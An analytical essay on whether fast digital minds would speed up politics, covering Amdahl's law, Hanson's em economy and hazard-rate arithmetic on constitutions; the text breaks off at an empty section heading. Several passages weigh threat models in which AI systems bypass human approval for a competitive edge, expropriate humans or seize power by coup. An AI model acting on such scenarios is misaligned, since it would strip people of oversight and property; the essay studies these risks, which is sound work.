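# Would faster minds make history go faster? Superintelligence and the pace of social and political change

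## The claim and the ways to measure speed

Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Most writing on the subject is about how capable such a mind would be, but a smaller literature covers how fast it would be and how its speed would affect everyone else's history. A digital mind, which runs on computers and could be a trained AI system or a copied human brain, might have a thousand thoughts in the time a person has one. If many such minds traded, argued, made laws and fought with one another, their politics might go through centuries of change in a single year. Human property, constitutions and peace between states might then not last a human lifetime.

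Calendar time is the time that passes for people and the physical world, and subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. The speed ratio, s, is the number of subjective years a mind has in one calendar year, so s = 1 for a human. Writers assume very different values. The scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *The AI Agent Report 2027*, has AI programmers working at 30 times the speed of the best human ones. The economist Robin Hanson takes about 1,000 as typical for emulated human brains, and other writers assume a million or more. At s = 1,000, a subjective year lasts just under nine hours of calendar time. At a million, it lasts about thirty seconds, according to *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*.

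The claim that faster minds would speed up history comes in a strong form and two weaker ones:

1. The strong claim: political change scales with s. At s = 1,000, one calendar year holds a millennium of politics, and a constitution that would have lasted two centuries among people lasts 73 days.
2. The partial claim: some kinds of political change speed up, and others keep roughly their old pace.
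3. The outrunning claim: change comes faster than human courts, legislatures and voters can respond to it, whatever its exact relation to s.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, comes close to the strong claim in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He addresses readers who expect a year with advanced AI to go well, and asks them to picture machines making "decisions and actions 10 million times faster than us" for 10 million subjective years. One reader asked in reply whether the actions would really speed up along with the decisions, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

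The strong claim holds only if nearly every step of politics speeds up, while the outrunning claim requires much less. Suppose s is 1,000 but change speeds up only tenfold. The strong claim then overestimates the speedup by a factor of a hundred. Yet a parliament that votes on one budget a year would still face as much change between budgets as it used to face in a decade, which may be enough to stop it from functioning.

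### Why anyone expects fast minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reference page *Speed superintelligence* briefly defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom distinguished it from collective superintelligence, which comes from many smaller minds working together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. His simplest example is an emulated brain on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes his description of an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed (s = 10,000), which writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and sees a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over what feels like several hours. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual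 work in one working day.

The case for such speeds usually starts from hardware. In the extract that makes up AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom wrote that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, which is seven orders of magnitude faster. Signals in nerve fibres travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. From the difference in clock rates, Bostrom concluded only that machines have an advantage on problems that cannot be split into parallel pieces, because a brain cannot fit much more than a hundred sequential operations into a second and so has to work massively in parallel. Others have simply treated the ratio of the two frequencies, about 10 million, as the ratio of thinking speeds.

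That division does not work, as Ege Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most AI models run, has a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful piece of thinking finishes in one tick. A single matrix multiplication, the basic operation of these models, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on the chip he examined, and about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently. A large language model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, all done one after the other. That makes 200 steps of 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. The same chip can serve many users at once, but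 this does not speed up any one train of thought.

Hardware has improved since Erdil's 2024 calculation. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that the company now serves at over 1,200 tokens a second, 24 times Erdil's figure. A participant in the discussion under Erdil's post equates 50 tokens with roughly 20 words and credits a quick typist with about one word a second. By those estimates, the newer model writes nearly 500 times as fast as a quick typist. In conversation, however, people are faster. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts the delay before a chat model's first token at about half a second, and so rates such models at one or two exchanges a second, against five to ten in natural human talk. A present-day model therefore has one s for drafting and another for taking turns, and the ratio has no meaning for work the model cannot do at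 all.

None of this shows that very fast minds are impossible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (2025) argues that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people even if one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations in series. This is a claim about what physics permits, and is not meant as a forecast of what simulating a neuron would take. Gwern Branwen, in *LLMs can be faster*, likewise finds no law of nature that requires a human-level AI to think at human speed. Cost is a more immediate obstacle. An engineer who works on AI chips told Erdil that hardware with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times faster than a brain. But it would need some 300,000 times the silicon, and he expected nobody to build it because slower, shared chips earn more. A value like s = 1,000 is therefore an assumption about future engineering and prices,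 not a measurement.

### What speed cannot supply

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already asked, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, whether speed was the right thing to worry about. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

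Vinge thought even weak superhumanity would be powerful. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would surely, within some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. But speed only multiplies what a mind can already do. A pack of dogs at s = 1,000 would quarrel far more often in a calendar year but would still have no political institutions to change. Fast minds of human quality might go quickly through the kinds of change already seen in human history, but minds of higher quality might have a different and possibly calmer politics, and we can't tell from the speed ratio whether they would.

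In present systems, speed also trades off against answer quality. Erdil's commenters note that a model with fewer layers answers sooner but worse. The fastest models are therefore not necessarily the ones best able to govern.

### Four rates that the claim runs together

Vinge also argued in his essay that faster thought would speed up history. Animals, he said, can adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought machines that run such trials even faster would bring an equally large break with the past. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an early debate on the essay, summarized this as the claim that rates of "progress" increase with processor speed. "Progress" here covers at least four quantities, which can change independently.

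Subjective speed is s itself, which differs from the number of decisions made per calendar year. A society whose members think 100 times faster than people, but act only once a century, would look almost motionless from outside. Organisations also act more slowly than their members. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retailer Target, where an employee can stop a shoplifter within seconds, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Speeding up the employee does not speed up the company by the same factor. The number of decisions can also rise with no change in s, because an operator can run 200,000 copies of a program side by side.

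Economic growth has sped up sharply twice while human brains kept running at the same speed (s = 1). Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates of the economic doubling time, the calendar time in which total output doubles: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial ones. Growth thus sped up by a factor of about 250 and then by about 140. Another jump of similar size, which faster minds might cause, would bring the doubling time to about two weeks.

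The fourth rate is how fast one generation of agents replaces another, and it is perhaps the most neglected rate for politics. Human regimes change partly because their founders die and people who never swore loyalty to them grow up. In the AI Impacts extract, Bostrom points out that software can be copied within moments, whereas a new human starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learned. He adds that microprocessors, unlike brains, don't decay after some decades of subjective time. So a developer could replace a whole population of agents every month at s = 1, or keep the same agents in office for a thousand subjective years. "A millennium of politics" could therefore span thousands of generations or only one.

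### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, estimated how much faster a computer could run if only part of its work were sped up. He was arguing against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and this housekeeping had to run in sequence. Special-purpose machines might cut it to a half or, at best, a third of that share. Even then, the housekeeping would limit the whole machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors the builder added.

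Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, which Saylor Academy sets out in a course text, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps that speed up, s is the factor by which those steps speed up, and S is the speed-up of the whole process. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). For example, a 20-hour job with one hour of unavoidable sequential work cannot run more than 20 times faster.

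Now take a political reform that needs ten years among people. Nine of those years go on argument, drafting and bargaining, which fast minds could take over, and the remaining year goes on steps that keep their old length. Then p = 0.9. At s = 1,000 the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the fixed year remains, and the reform as a whole goes about 10 times faster. If the fixed steps take only a tenth of a year, p is 0.99 and the reform is over in about 40 days, some 91 times faster. The same sum for other values gives these overall speed-ups:

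| Share of the process that speeds up (p) | s = 30 | s = 1,000 | s = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 29 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 million |

At p = 0.9, raising s from 1,000 to Critch's 10 million adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. Even half of the strong claim's thousandfold speedup requires a p of 0.999, which leaves less than four days of fixed steps in a ten-year reform. The outrunning claim holds easily much higher up the table.

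A bottleneck is a step that does not get faster when thinking does, and politics has many. Anything that depends on construction has to wait for the concrete to set. Experiments on crops, drugs or schools take as long as the crops, patients and pupils need. The law fixes the dates of many elections. Human consent may be the hardest step to speed up, since people have to hear a proposal, think it over and talk to their neighbours. One of Critch's readers points out that a fast AI could give thousands of people its full attention at the same time. It could then reach more people in a week, but each of them would still decide at human speed. Faster movement also takes more energy. Another reader notes that the energy needed for a movement rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the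 writer Kevin Kelly's general objection, based on considerations like these, that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because progress soon has to wait for slower processes.

Kelly's objection is strong if p stays fixed, but p may change. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same while part of it accelerates, but people redesign jobs when one part becomes faster, and fast minds could do so too. They could replace an experiment with a simulation, or settle among themselves a matter that once went to a vote. Competition would encourage such changes. If waiting for human approval slows an AI system down, then, as someone told one of Critch's critics, systems that bypass humans gain an edge over systems that wait, and so do people who delegate more of their decisions. Unlike the time concrete takes to set, elections and consent remain bottlenecks only while somebody with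 power insists on them.

We can conclude very little from the speed ratio until we know which steps of a particular process sped up, which did not, and why. This applies to any period of rapid change, past or predicted.

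## Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson of George Mason University has written the most detailed account of a society of fast minds, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He assumes that engineers will be able to copy human brains into computers before they can write software that matches people at most jobs, and he applies standard economics, physics and sociology to the resulting world. To make an em, his word for an emulated brain, someone scans a particular human brain, records its cells and connections, and builds a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough em reacts much as the original person would, so it can do that person's job.

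Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before human-level AI, which now looks doubtful. He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10%, and at that pace the full distance would take two to four centuries. AI systems have since advanced much faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Much of his model still applies, because developers can also copy trained AI systems and run them at different speeds. The parts about loyalty, ageing and gratitude apply less well to AI, since they depend on ems having human psychology.

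### Why a thousand times human speed

A brain does many small calculations in parallel, so an em can run faster on more processors. In the summary that follows Hanson's *Introduction*, ems run at speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and cost is proportional to speed over the whole range. An em at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs a thousand times as much per calendar hour as one at human speed, but it also does a thousand times the work. Since a unit of work costs about the same at any speed, employers can choose speeds for other reasons. For example, managers run fast because a fast manager can coordinate more tasks.

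Faster ems also suit smaller bodies and have to be closer together to meet. At s = 1,000, the robot body that feels natural to an em is about two millimetres tall, and two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson therefore puts nearly all ems in a few dense, hot cities. Most of them do office work in virtual reality, and humans live outside these cities.

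Hanson writes that fast thinking should not raise the em economy's growth rate by much. He attributes its growth mainly to factories making workers as quickly as they make machines, whereas today's economy has to wait for children to grow up. The em economy can then double about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that time using 3D printers, in a passage that Bryan Caplan, another economist, quotes in a critical review on Econlib (2016). Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson settles on an economic doubling time of one month.

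Hanson gets the figure of 1,000 by combining that month with the length of a career. He expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after roughly a subjective century an em can no longer compete with younger workers. On the podcast he explained that s = 1,000 is the speed at which this century fits into one doubling of the economy (a thousand months is 83 years). Slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers were over.

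Hanson concludes that the em world would seem more stable than ours to the ems who live in it, even though its economy would grow much faster. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a monthly doubling would be 180 times faster. But the typical em thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, so for that em the economy takes 83 subjective years to double, more than five times as long as it takes for us.

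### Three eras and a fourth

Hanson also argues for a monthly doubling from the two historical jumps in growth that Bostrom reports, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. In his book, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years rather than every 6.3, which makes the second jump a factor of about 67 instead of 140. Another jump of between 67 and 250 times would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

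He estimates the length of the em era in a similar way. The economy doubled seven to ten times in each of the three earlier eras. Ten doublings at a month each would take less than a year, and the economy might then be ready for another era, perhaps one in which it doubles in hours. He therefore claims that the age of em may last only a year or two, which is one or two thousand years for the typical em. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that after this "something else may happen, I know not what".

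The statistics behind this are in a paper that Hanson had begun almost two decades earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest of them from two million years ago. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the series infers it from population, and the oldest population figures rest on genetic evidence. Hanson tried two models. One simply adds up four economies, each growing at its own constant rate. The other uses three, and joins an old economy x to a new one y by the formula

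C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here a controls how abruptly the new economy takes over, from a long overlap when a is near zero to a sudden switch when a is large. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry grew alongside farming.

The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their forecasts differ widely. If the next jump resembles an earlier one, the three-part model gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The four-part model gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which earlier jump the next one resembles. At four years per doubling, an era of ten doublings would last 40 years.

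There are other reasons to be careful with the shorter figures. One of the three jumps that the three-part model draws on is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which are hardly the same kind of thing. The model also gives industry a natural doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson put this down to a slow transition that was only half complete. But world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to David Roodman, a researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, so the economy showed little sign of moving towards 6.3 years. The model also had sample dates for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, that had already passed when Hanson published that version.

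Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls Hanson's approach "sui generis" and fits a single accelerating curve instead. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55, and is subject to random shocks. Each doubling of output therefore makes growth about 46% faster. The farming and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations along this curve, so there are no separate eras whose lengths one could extrapolate. This model also has a problem, because it predicts that world output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could either speed up greatly or collapse.

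The historical pattern is a fair reason to take another large jump seriously, but it can't support an estimate as exact as a year or two. Hanson is also cautious in the book, where he calls these predictions "fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few data points. Hanson (2000), in a later version of the paper, writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and faster mode of growth.

Caplan thinks even this is too generous. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, because a growing economy needs land, permits and raw materials as well as workers, and zoning alone could hold it up. In their exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and people eventually got past those obstacles. Caplan replied that a monthly doubling requires them to get past an accelerating series of obstacles. He put the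 chance that ems would bring it about at one in a million at most, but supported that number only with his general distrust of fantastic claims. His point about the series still seems arithmetically right to me, because permits that take a year only slightly delay an economy that doubles every 15 years but stop one that doubles every month.

### Clans, classes and ghosts

Employers can have as many copies as they like of the best workers, so Hanson expects competition to send most wages to copies of about a thousand people. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Members of a clan trust one another more than identical twins do, and the clan borrows money, bargains with employers and is legally responsible for what its members do. According to the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, most ems at any one time are temporary copies who exist only long enough to do a short task.

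Hanson also expects ems to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, with higher status for faster ems. Ems at different speeds develop different cultures and may occupy different parts of a city. Equal votes work badly among them because in a calendar month, an em at s = 1,000 lives 83 years and one in the next class up lives about 670, so the two would be unlikely to agree on how often to hold elections. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. If a city extended that rule to humans, each human would have a thousandth of a typical em's vote.

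Hanson expects less democracy in any case. A ruler can think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with temporary copies of trusted ems. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, and the resulting lobbying would be expensive.

Some features of this world would make an upheaval less likely than among people. Most ems are old in subjective terms, and Hanson thinks older minds prefer peace. Employers and governments can also place ems in simulations that they can't tell from real life, so an em whose colleague invites it to join a coup has to consider that the conversation may be a loyalty test. Hanson expects the ems' poverty to make war more likely and their age to make it less likely. He also expects their large cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones, which matter most to anyone whose savings are in those cities.

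When ems can no longer compete, they retire by slowing down, since running slowly is cheap. Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts. The retirees can in principle live indefinitely, but they depend on institutions run by much faster ems, and a revolution or collapse could kill them. Humans, who are naturally slow, depend on the same institutions and face the same risk.

Hanson worked out how slowly a retiree might run with help from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. Grace (2015) explains the reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. Halving an em's speed halves its computing costs, but the em still needs the same amount of memory to store its brain. Once memory costs more than computing, slowing down further saves little, so the slowest ems should run at about the speed where the two costs are equal. From current hardware prices, Hanson put this speed between a millionth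 and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

Grace then asked how much time such an em would have experienced if it had been running since the universe began. At the middle estimate, it would have experienced about a year. She gives a thousand years for the fastest of these retirees, but they run at a millionth of human speed, so the figure should be closer to 14,000. An em economy that lasted a thousand years would last about three seconds for the middle retiree. Hanson's whole em era would pass in a minute or less even for the fastest retirees, so they would have no time to notice a change of government or move their savings somewhere safer.

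### Caplan's objection

Humans start the em era owning everything, and Hanson argues that they could keep a good deal of it. They can't earn wages, but they hold land, shares and patents in an economy that doubles every month. Their fraction of the world's wealth falls, but the value of what they own rises quickly. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the new world. People today don't kill retirees and take their houses, partly because they have personal ties to them, and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on.

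Later in the book, Hanson adds that human assets are safe only while em civilisation stays stable, and he finds it hard to give much assurance that it will do so for tens of thousands of subjective years. At s = 1,000, a human who hopes to live another 50 years needs that stability to last 50,000 subjective years, about five times as long as the 10,000 years since farming began.

Caplan based a calculation on this admission. He supposed that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Ems go through so many generations in a human year, he wrote, that the annual chance comes to around 40%. Humans would lose their dominance within the lifetime of the first people to meet ems. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman later generalized the argument to wars and expropriations at digital speed.

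Caplan's 40% requires about 100 generations a year, each lasting ten subjective years at s = 1,000. That is short for a population with century-long careers, and it isn't clear what counts as a generation among adults who copy themselves. The table keeps his 0.5% and varies the length of a generation.

| Subjective length of a generation | Risk over 1 calendar year | Over 2 years | Over 50 years |
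|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 25 years | 18% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 100 years | 5% | 10% | 92% |

The length matters a great deal for an em era of a year or two but hardly at all for a human lifetime, because expropriation over a lifetime is close to certain in every row. Caplan's 0.5% is an illustration, and he offers no evidence for it.

He also expects the risk to grow. In a short summary of his views, also on Econlib, he predicts that ems would form a radically separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. At 25 subjective years each, four generations would take about five weeks of human time. Humans would then be a small minority who own most of the wealth and have nothing to contribute, while the far larger em population lives close to subsistence. Caplan thinks this could end in genocide.

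Hanson's ems would drift more slowly than that, because they are copies of people who grew up among humans, and many would still remember doing so after five weeks. But keeping up the friendship would be hard, because while an em slowed down to human speed for an hour's visit, its colleagues would live through six weeks. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans but no respect, and he lists memory of the human era among the things that would divide ems from one another.

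Caplan does not expect any of this to happen, because he thinks people would select docile minds for copying and that docile ems would be no serious threat. His warning applies if ems are as human as Hanson assumes. It is also in tension with his doubts about growth, since on Hanson's reasoning about careers, a slow economy gives employers little reason to run ems very fast. If ems only doubled today's growth rate, the economy would take about seven and a half years to double, and a century-long career would fit into one doubling at s = 13. With generations of 25 subjective years, Caplan's 0.5% would then add up to about 12% over half a century.

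### Law instead of shared values

In the exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the first year or two. Caplan then asked whether his own calculation was wrong and, if so, why, but Hanson did not answer that in his reply.

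He had given a fuller defence of the retirees' position before the book came out, in blog posts about robots in general. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire in, he argued, would care much less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether they obey the law and leave the retiree's property alone. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his response to the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that people have learned to live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These methods work between people who disagree about almost everything, because each side only has to know what behaviour to expect from the other and speak a language the other can translate.

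Hanson therefore recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances of interest include both. The same institutions, he argues, should keep the peace among robots and between robots and humans, with as few formal distinctions as possible. The weak are then safe because the strong need the same law to protect them from each other. Later writers have made related arguments for giving AI systems property rights.

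This is a good answer to the danger of an attack on humans alone. If ems keep their retirement savings under the same law, a city that seized human shares would alarm every em who planned to retire. The temptation to seize human wealth would also weaken over time, as humans hold a smaller fraction of the total. The separate identity Caplan describes would matter less, because the arrangement never depended on affection.

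The answer is much weaker if the legal order breaks down. Because humans and ems would share institutions, an em revolution that wiped out em property claims would wipe out human ones too. Hanson concedes in the same post that war and theft still happen, and that nobody can guarantee their recent decline will continue.

Better law also doesn't change the number of subjective years in a human life. Suppose it cuts Caplan's risk tenfold, to 0.05% per generation of 25 years. The chance of expropriation is then only 2% in the first calendar year, but still 63% over 50 years. To be safe for a lifetime, humans would need institutions that grow more secure as they age or that start out far more secure than any so far. Hanson gives reasons why shared law should reduce the danger, but no reason to think it would do so by that much.

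Enforcement is also a problem. Hanson says that peace between strangers depends on making commitments and monitoring key acts. But a trial that takes three subjective months at s = 1,000 is over in about two hours, so a human owner could sleep through it. Humans would need fast agents to watch the courts for them, and those agents would be subject to the same courts.

Hanson could make a better reply from his own growth figures. Caplan assumes that danger builds up with subjective time. If it builds up with economic change instead, it should be measured in doublings of the economy, and an em era of ten doublings might be about as turbulent as the whole industrial era so far. That would still be a lot of upheaval, but much less than a thousand or two thousand years' worth. Even this reply covers only the em era. Monthly doublings could not continue for 50 years, because no physical economy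 could sustain 600 doublings. A person who is 30 when the ems arrive would spend perhaps two of their next 50 years in the world Hanson describes, and he makes no forecast for the other 48.

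## Bostrom and Shulman on wars and expropriations at digital speed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a whole human lifetime rather than Hanson's year or two, and they include digital minds of every kind. They argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at "historically typical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales", someone with a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

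The whole argument is one sentence in a list of short propositions, which is what remains of a book Bostrom and Shulman abandoned. They give no figures for the intervals or for the speed of digital minds, and they call the list very tentative and don't officially endorse it. The argument is also conditional. They do not predict that upheavals will keep their old intervals, and some of their other propositions give reasons to expect a change. The argument is best read as a condition for safety. For people to live securely among minds at s = 1,000, upheavals would have to become far rarer per subjective year than they have been among humans.

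Bostrom and Shulman propose several protections. Institutions to regulate dangerous inventions should be in place early, because faster innovation could make the means of mass destruction widely available. Several groups should jointly control any AI army or police force, so that no single group can use it for a coup. Governments should regulate the creation of digital minds, since anyone who can manufacture loyal voters can win elections, and a fast-growing population of copies would soon exhaust a universal basic income. Computer security would matter as much as border defence does now. Because nearly all future resources lie in space, states should also supplement the Outer Space Treaty, which bars them from claiming territory there. Finally, AI systems could permanently enforce constitutions and treaties, though Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could preserve a tyranny.

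### The arithmetic

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Gini-Type Index for Ageing/Rejuvenating Populations* (2014) gives the usual definition,

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where S(t) is the chance of lasting beyond age t and f(t) is the probability density of ending at that age. Only the exponential distribution has a hazard that stays the same at every age. If upheavals come at such a constant rate of λ per subjective year, the chance of none in T calendar years is

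P = exp(−λsT)

If λ = 1%, upheavals happen once a century on average at human speed. The chance of a year without one is 99%, and the chance of a half-century without one is 61%. At s = 1,000, the same λ gives an average of ten upheavals per calendar year, and the chance of a year without one falls to about one in 22,000.

At s = 1,000, people would have a 90% chance of 50 quiet calendar years only if upheavals came about once in 475,000 subjective years, which is longer than our species has existed. Even at s = 30, the speed in *AI 2027*, the interval would have to be about 14,000 subjective years. The table gives the chance of 50 quiet calendar years for several intervals.

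| Average subjective years between upheavals | s = 1 | s = 30 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 61% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 74% | 0.005% |
| 475,000 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% |

Caplan's 0.5% chance of expropriation per generation, with generations of 25 years, amounts to one expropriation every 5,000 years. That is far lower than the rate at which human institutions have fallen, although it looked like a pessimistic guess. The formula also assumes that upheavals keep pace with subjective time, which is doubtful for wars because armies have to build and move things.

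### How often constitutions and regimes fall

The best data are on constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitutional change in every independent state since 1789. The average constitution lasted 17 years. By their estimate, half end by age 18 and only 19% survive to 50. Their statistical model covers 571 replacements in 12,454 country-years, or about 4.6% a year. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of 900 constitutions reached 100, although many of the 900 were adopted too recently to have done so.

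A new constitution is not always an upheaval. Only about half of the replacements that Elkins and colleagues counted took effect within three years of a move towards or away from democracy. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, under what they describe as consistently authoritarian rule. Chile, on the other hand, kept Pinochet's constitution, with amendments, after returning to democracy. If only half of the replacements count as upheavals, λ is about 2.3%.

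*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) identifies more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, where a regime is the formal and informal rules that decide who gets power and keeps it. In the calm decades between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5% of regimes broke down each year. About 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and the rate was almost as high just after each world war. Coups were the most common cause. The count includes some peaceful changes, such as extending the vote from men to all adults, so the rate of violent upheaval is lower. A λ of 1% is therefore a fairly mild assumption for upheavals in general.

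Neither dataset counts expropriations, which matter most to human owners. A government can seize land without changing the constitution, and property rights can survive a coup. If only one constitutional replacement in ten came with mass expropriation, the rate would be 0.46% a year, and at s = 1,000 people should still expect nearly five mass expropriations in a calendar year.

Elkins and colleagues estimate that the average citizen outside North America and Western Europe will see six or seven constitutions in a lifetime, and most such citizens survive the changes. A fairer calculation would multiply λ by the chance that an upheaval ruins a particular person. At ten upheavals a year, a person would face 500 in half a century. To have a 90% chance of getting through them all, the person would need a risk of ruin below about one in 4,700 in each. Few revolutions have posed so small a risk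 to people who owned a large share of the country.

### If old institutions are safer

With a constant hazard, a 200-year-old constitution is as likely to fall next year as a two-year-old one. That seems wrong for many institutions, because people get used to them and plan around them. Elkins and his co-authors thought that age could make a constitution either less or more likely to fall, since it can also become outdated.

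Their data show a modest decline. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaks at about ten and thirty-five years, and constitutions only start to stabilize when they are nearly fifty. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a revised estimate from the book, in which the risk peaks once, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age fifteen, and falls to about 20 by age fifty. Those rates are too low for half of all constitutions to die by age nineteen, so the shape of the curve is probably more reliable than its height. Djuve and colleagues also describe young regimes as more fragile.

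Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a different pattern for whole states. In a study of 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, the risk of collapse rose steeply for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. If the same held in subjective time at s = 1,000, a new state would pass through those two centuries in 73 days. Its risk of collapse would then stay constant, as the formula assumes, but at its highest level.

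To see how much a falling hazard could help, take a much stronger decline than any of these studies found. Under Lindy's law, the expected remaining life of a thing is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that lifetimes then follow a power law. If expected remaining life equals present age, the hazard at age A is 2/A, and the chance of lasting another t years is

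P = (A / (A + t))²

A 200-year-old constitution then has a hazard of 1% a year, as in the earlier example. But at s = 1,000, its chance of surviving the first calendar year is (200/1,200)², or 2.8%, about 600 times the chance under a constant hazard. If it survives, it is 1,200 subjective years old and has a 30% chance of getting through the second year. If it reaches the tenth year, it has an 81% chance of getting through that one.

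So most of the danger comes at the beginning, but the constitution's chance of surviving all 50 years is still only about one in 63,000. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 920,000 subjective years old when the fast minds arrived. Its hazard would then be one in 460,000, almost exactly what the constant-hazard formula required.

Lindy's law also overstates how much safer constitutions become with age. It would cut the hazard by 70% between the ages of fifteen and fifty, while the estimate in the book falls by only a quarter. Moreover, an upheaval replaces the old regime with a new one, which is young and therefore fragile under the same law.

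Hazards can also fall with age even if no individual institution becomes safer. If some constitutions are weak and others strong, the weak ones fail early, and those still standing at fifty are mostly the strong ones. In that case, the outlook depends on whether any institution can be strong enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people build one that falls only once in 475,000 subjective years, and a 90% chance that they get the usual λ of 1%. The chance of 50 quiet years is then 9%, and practically all of it comes from the first possibility. Using an average λ of 0.9% would have given a chance of essentially zero. Uncertainty about λ therefore makes the outlook much better than the worked example suggests, but only for someone who thinks near-permanent institutions are possible.

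### Upheavals come in waves

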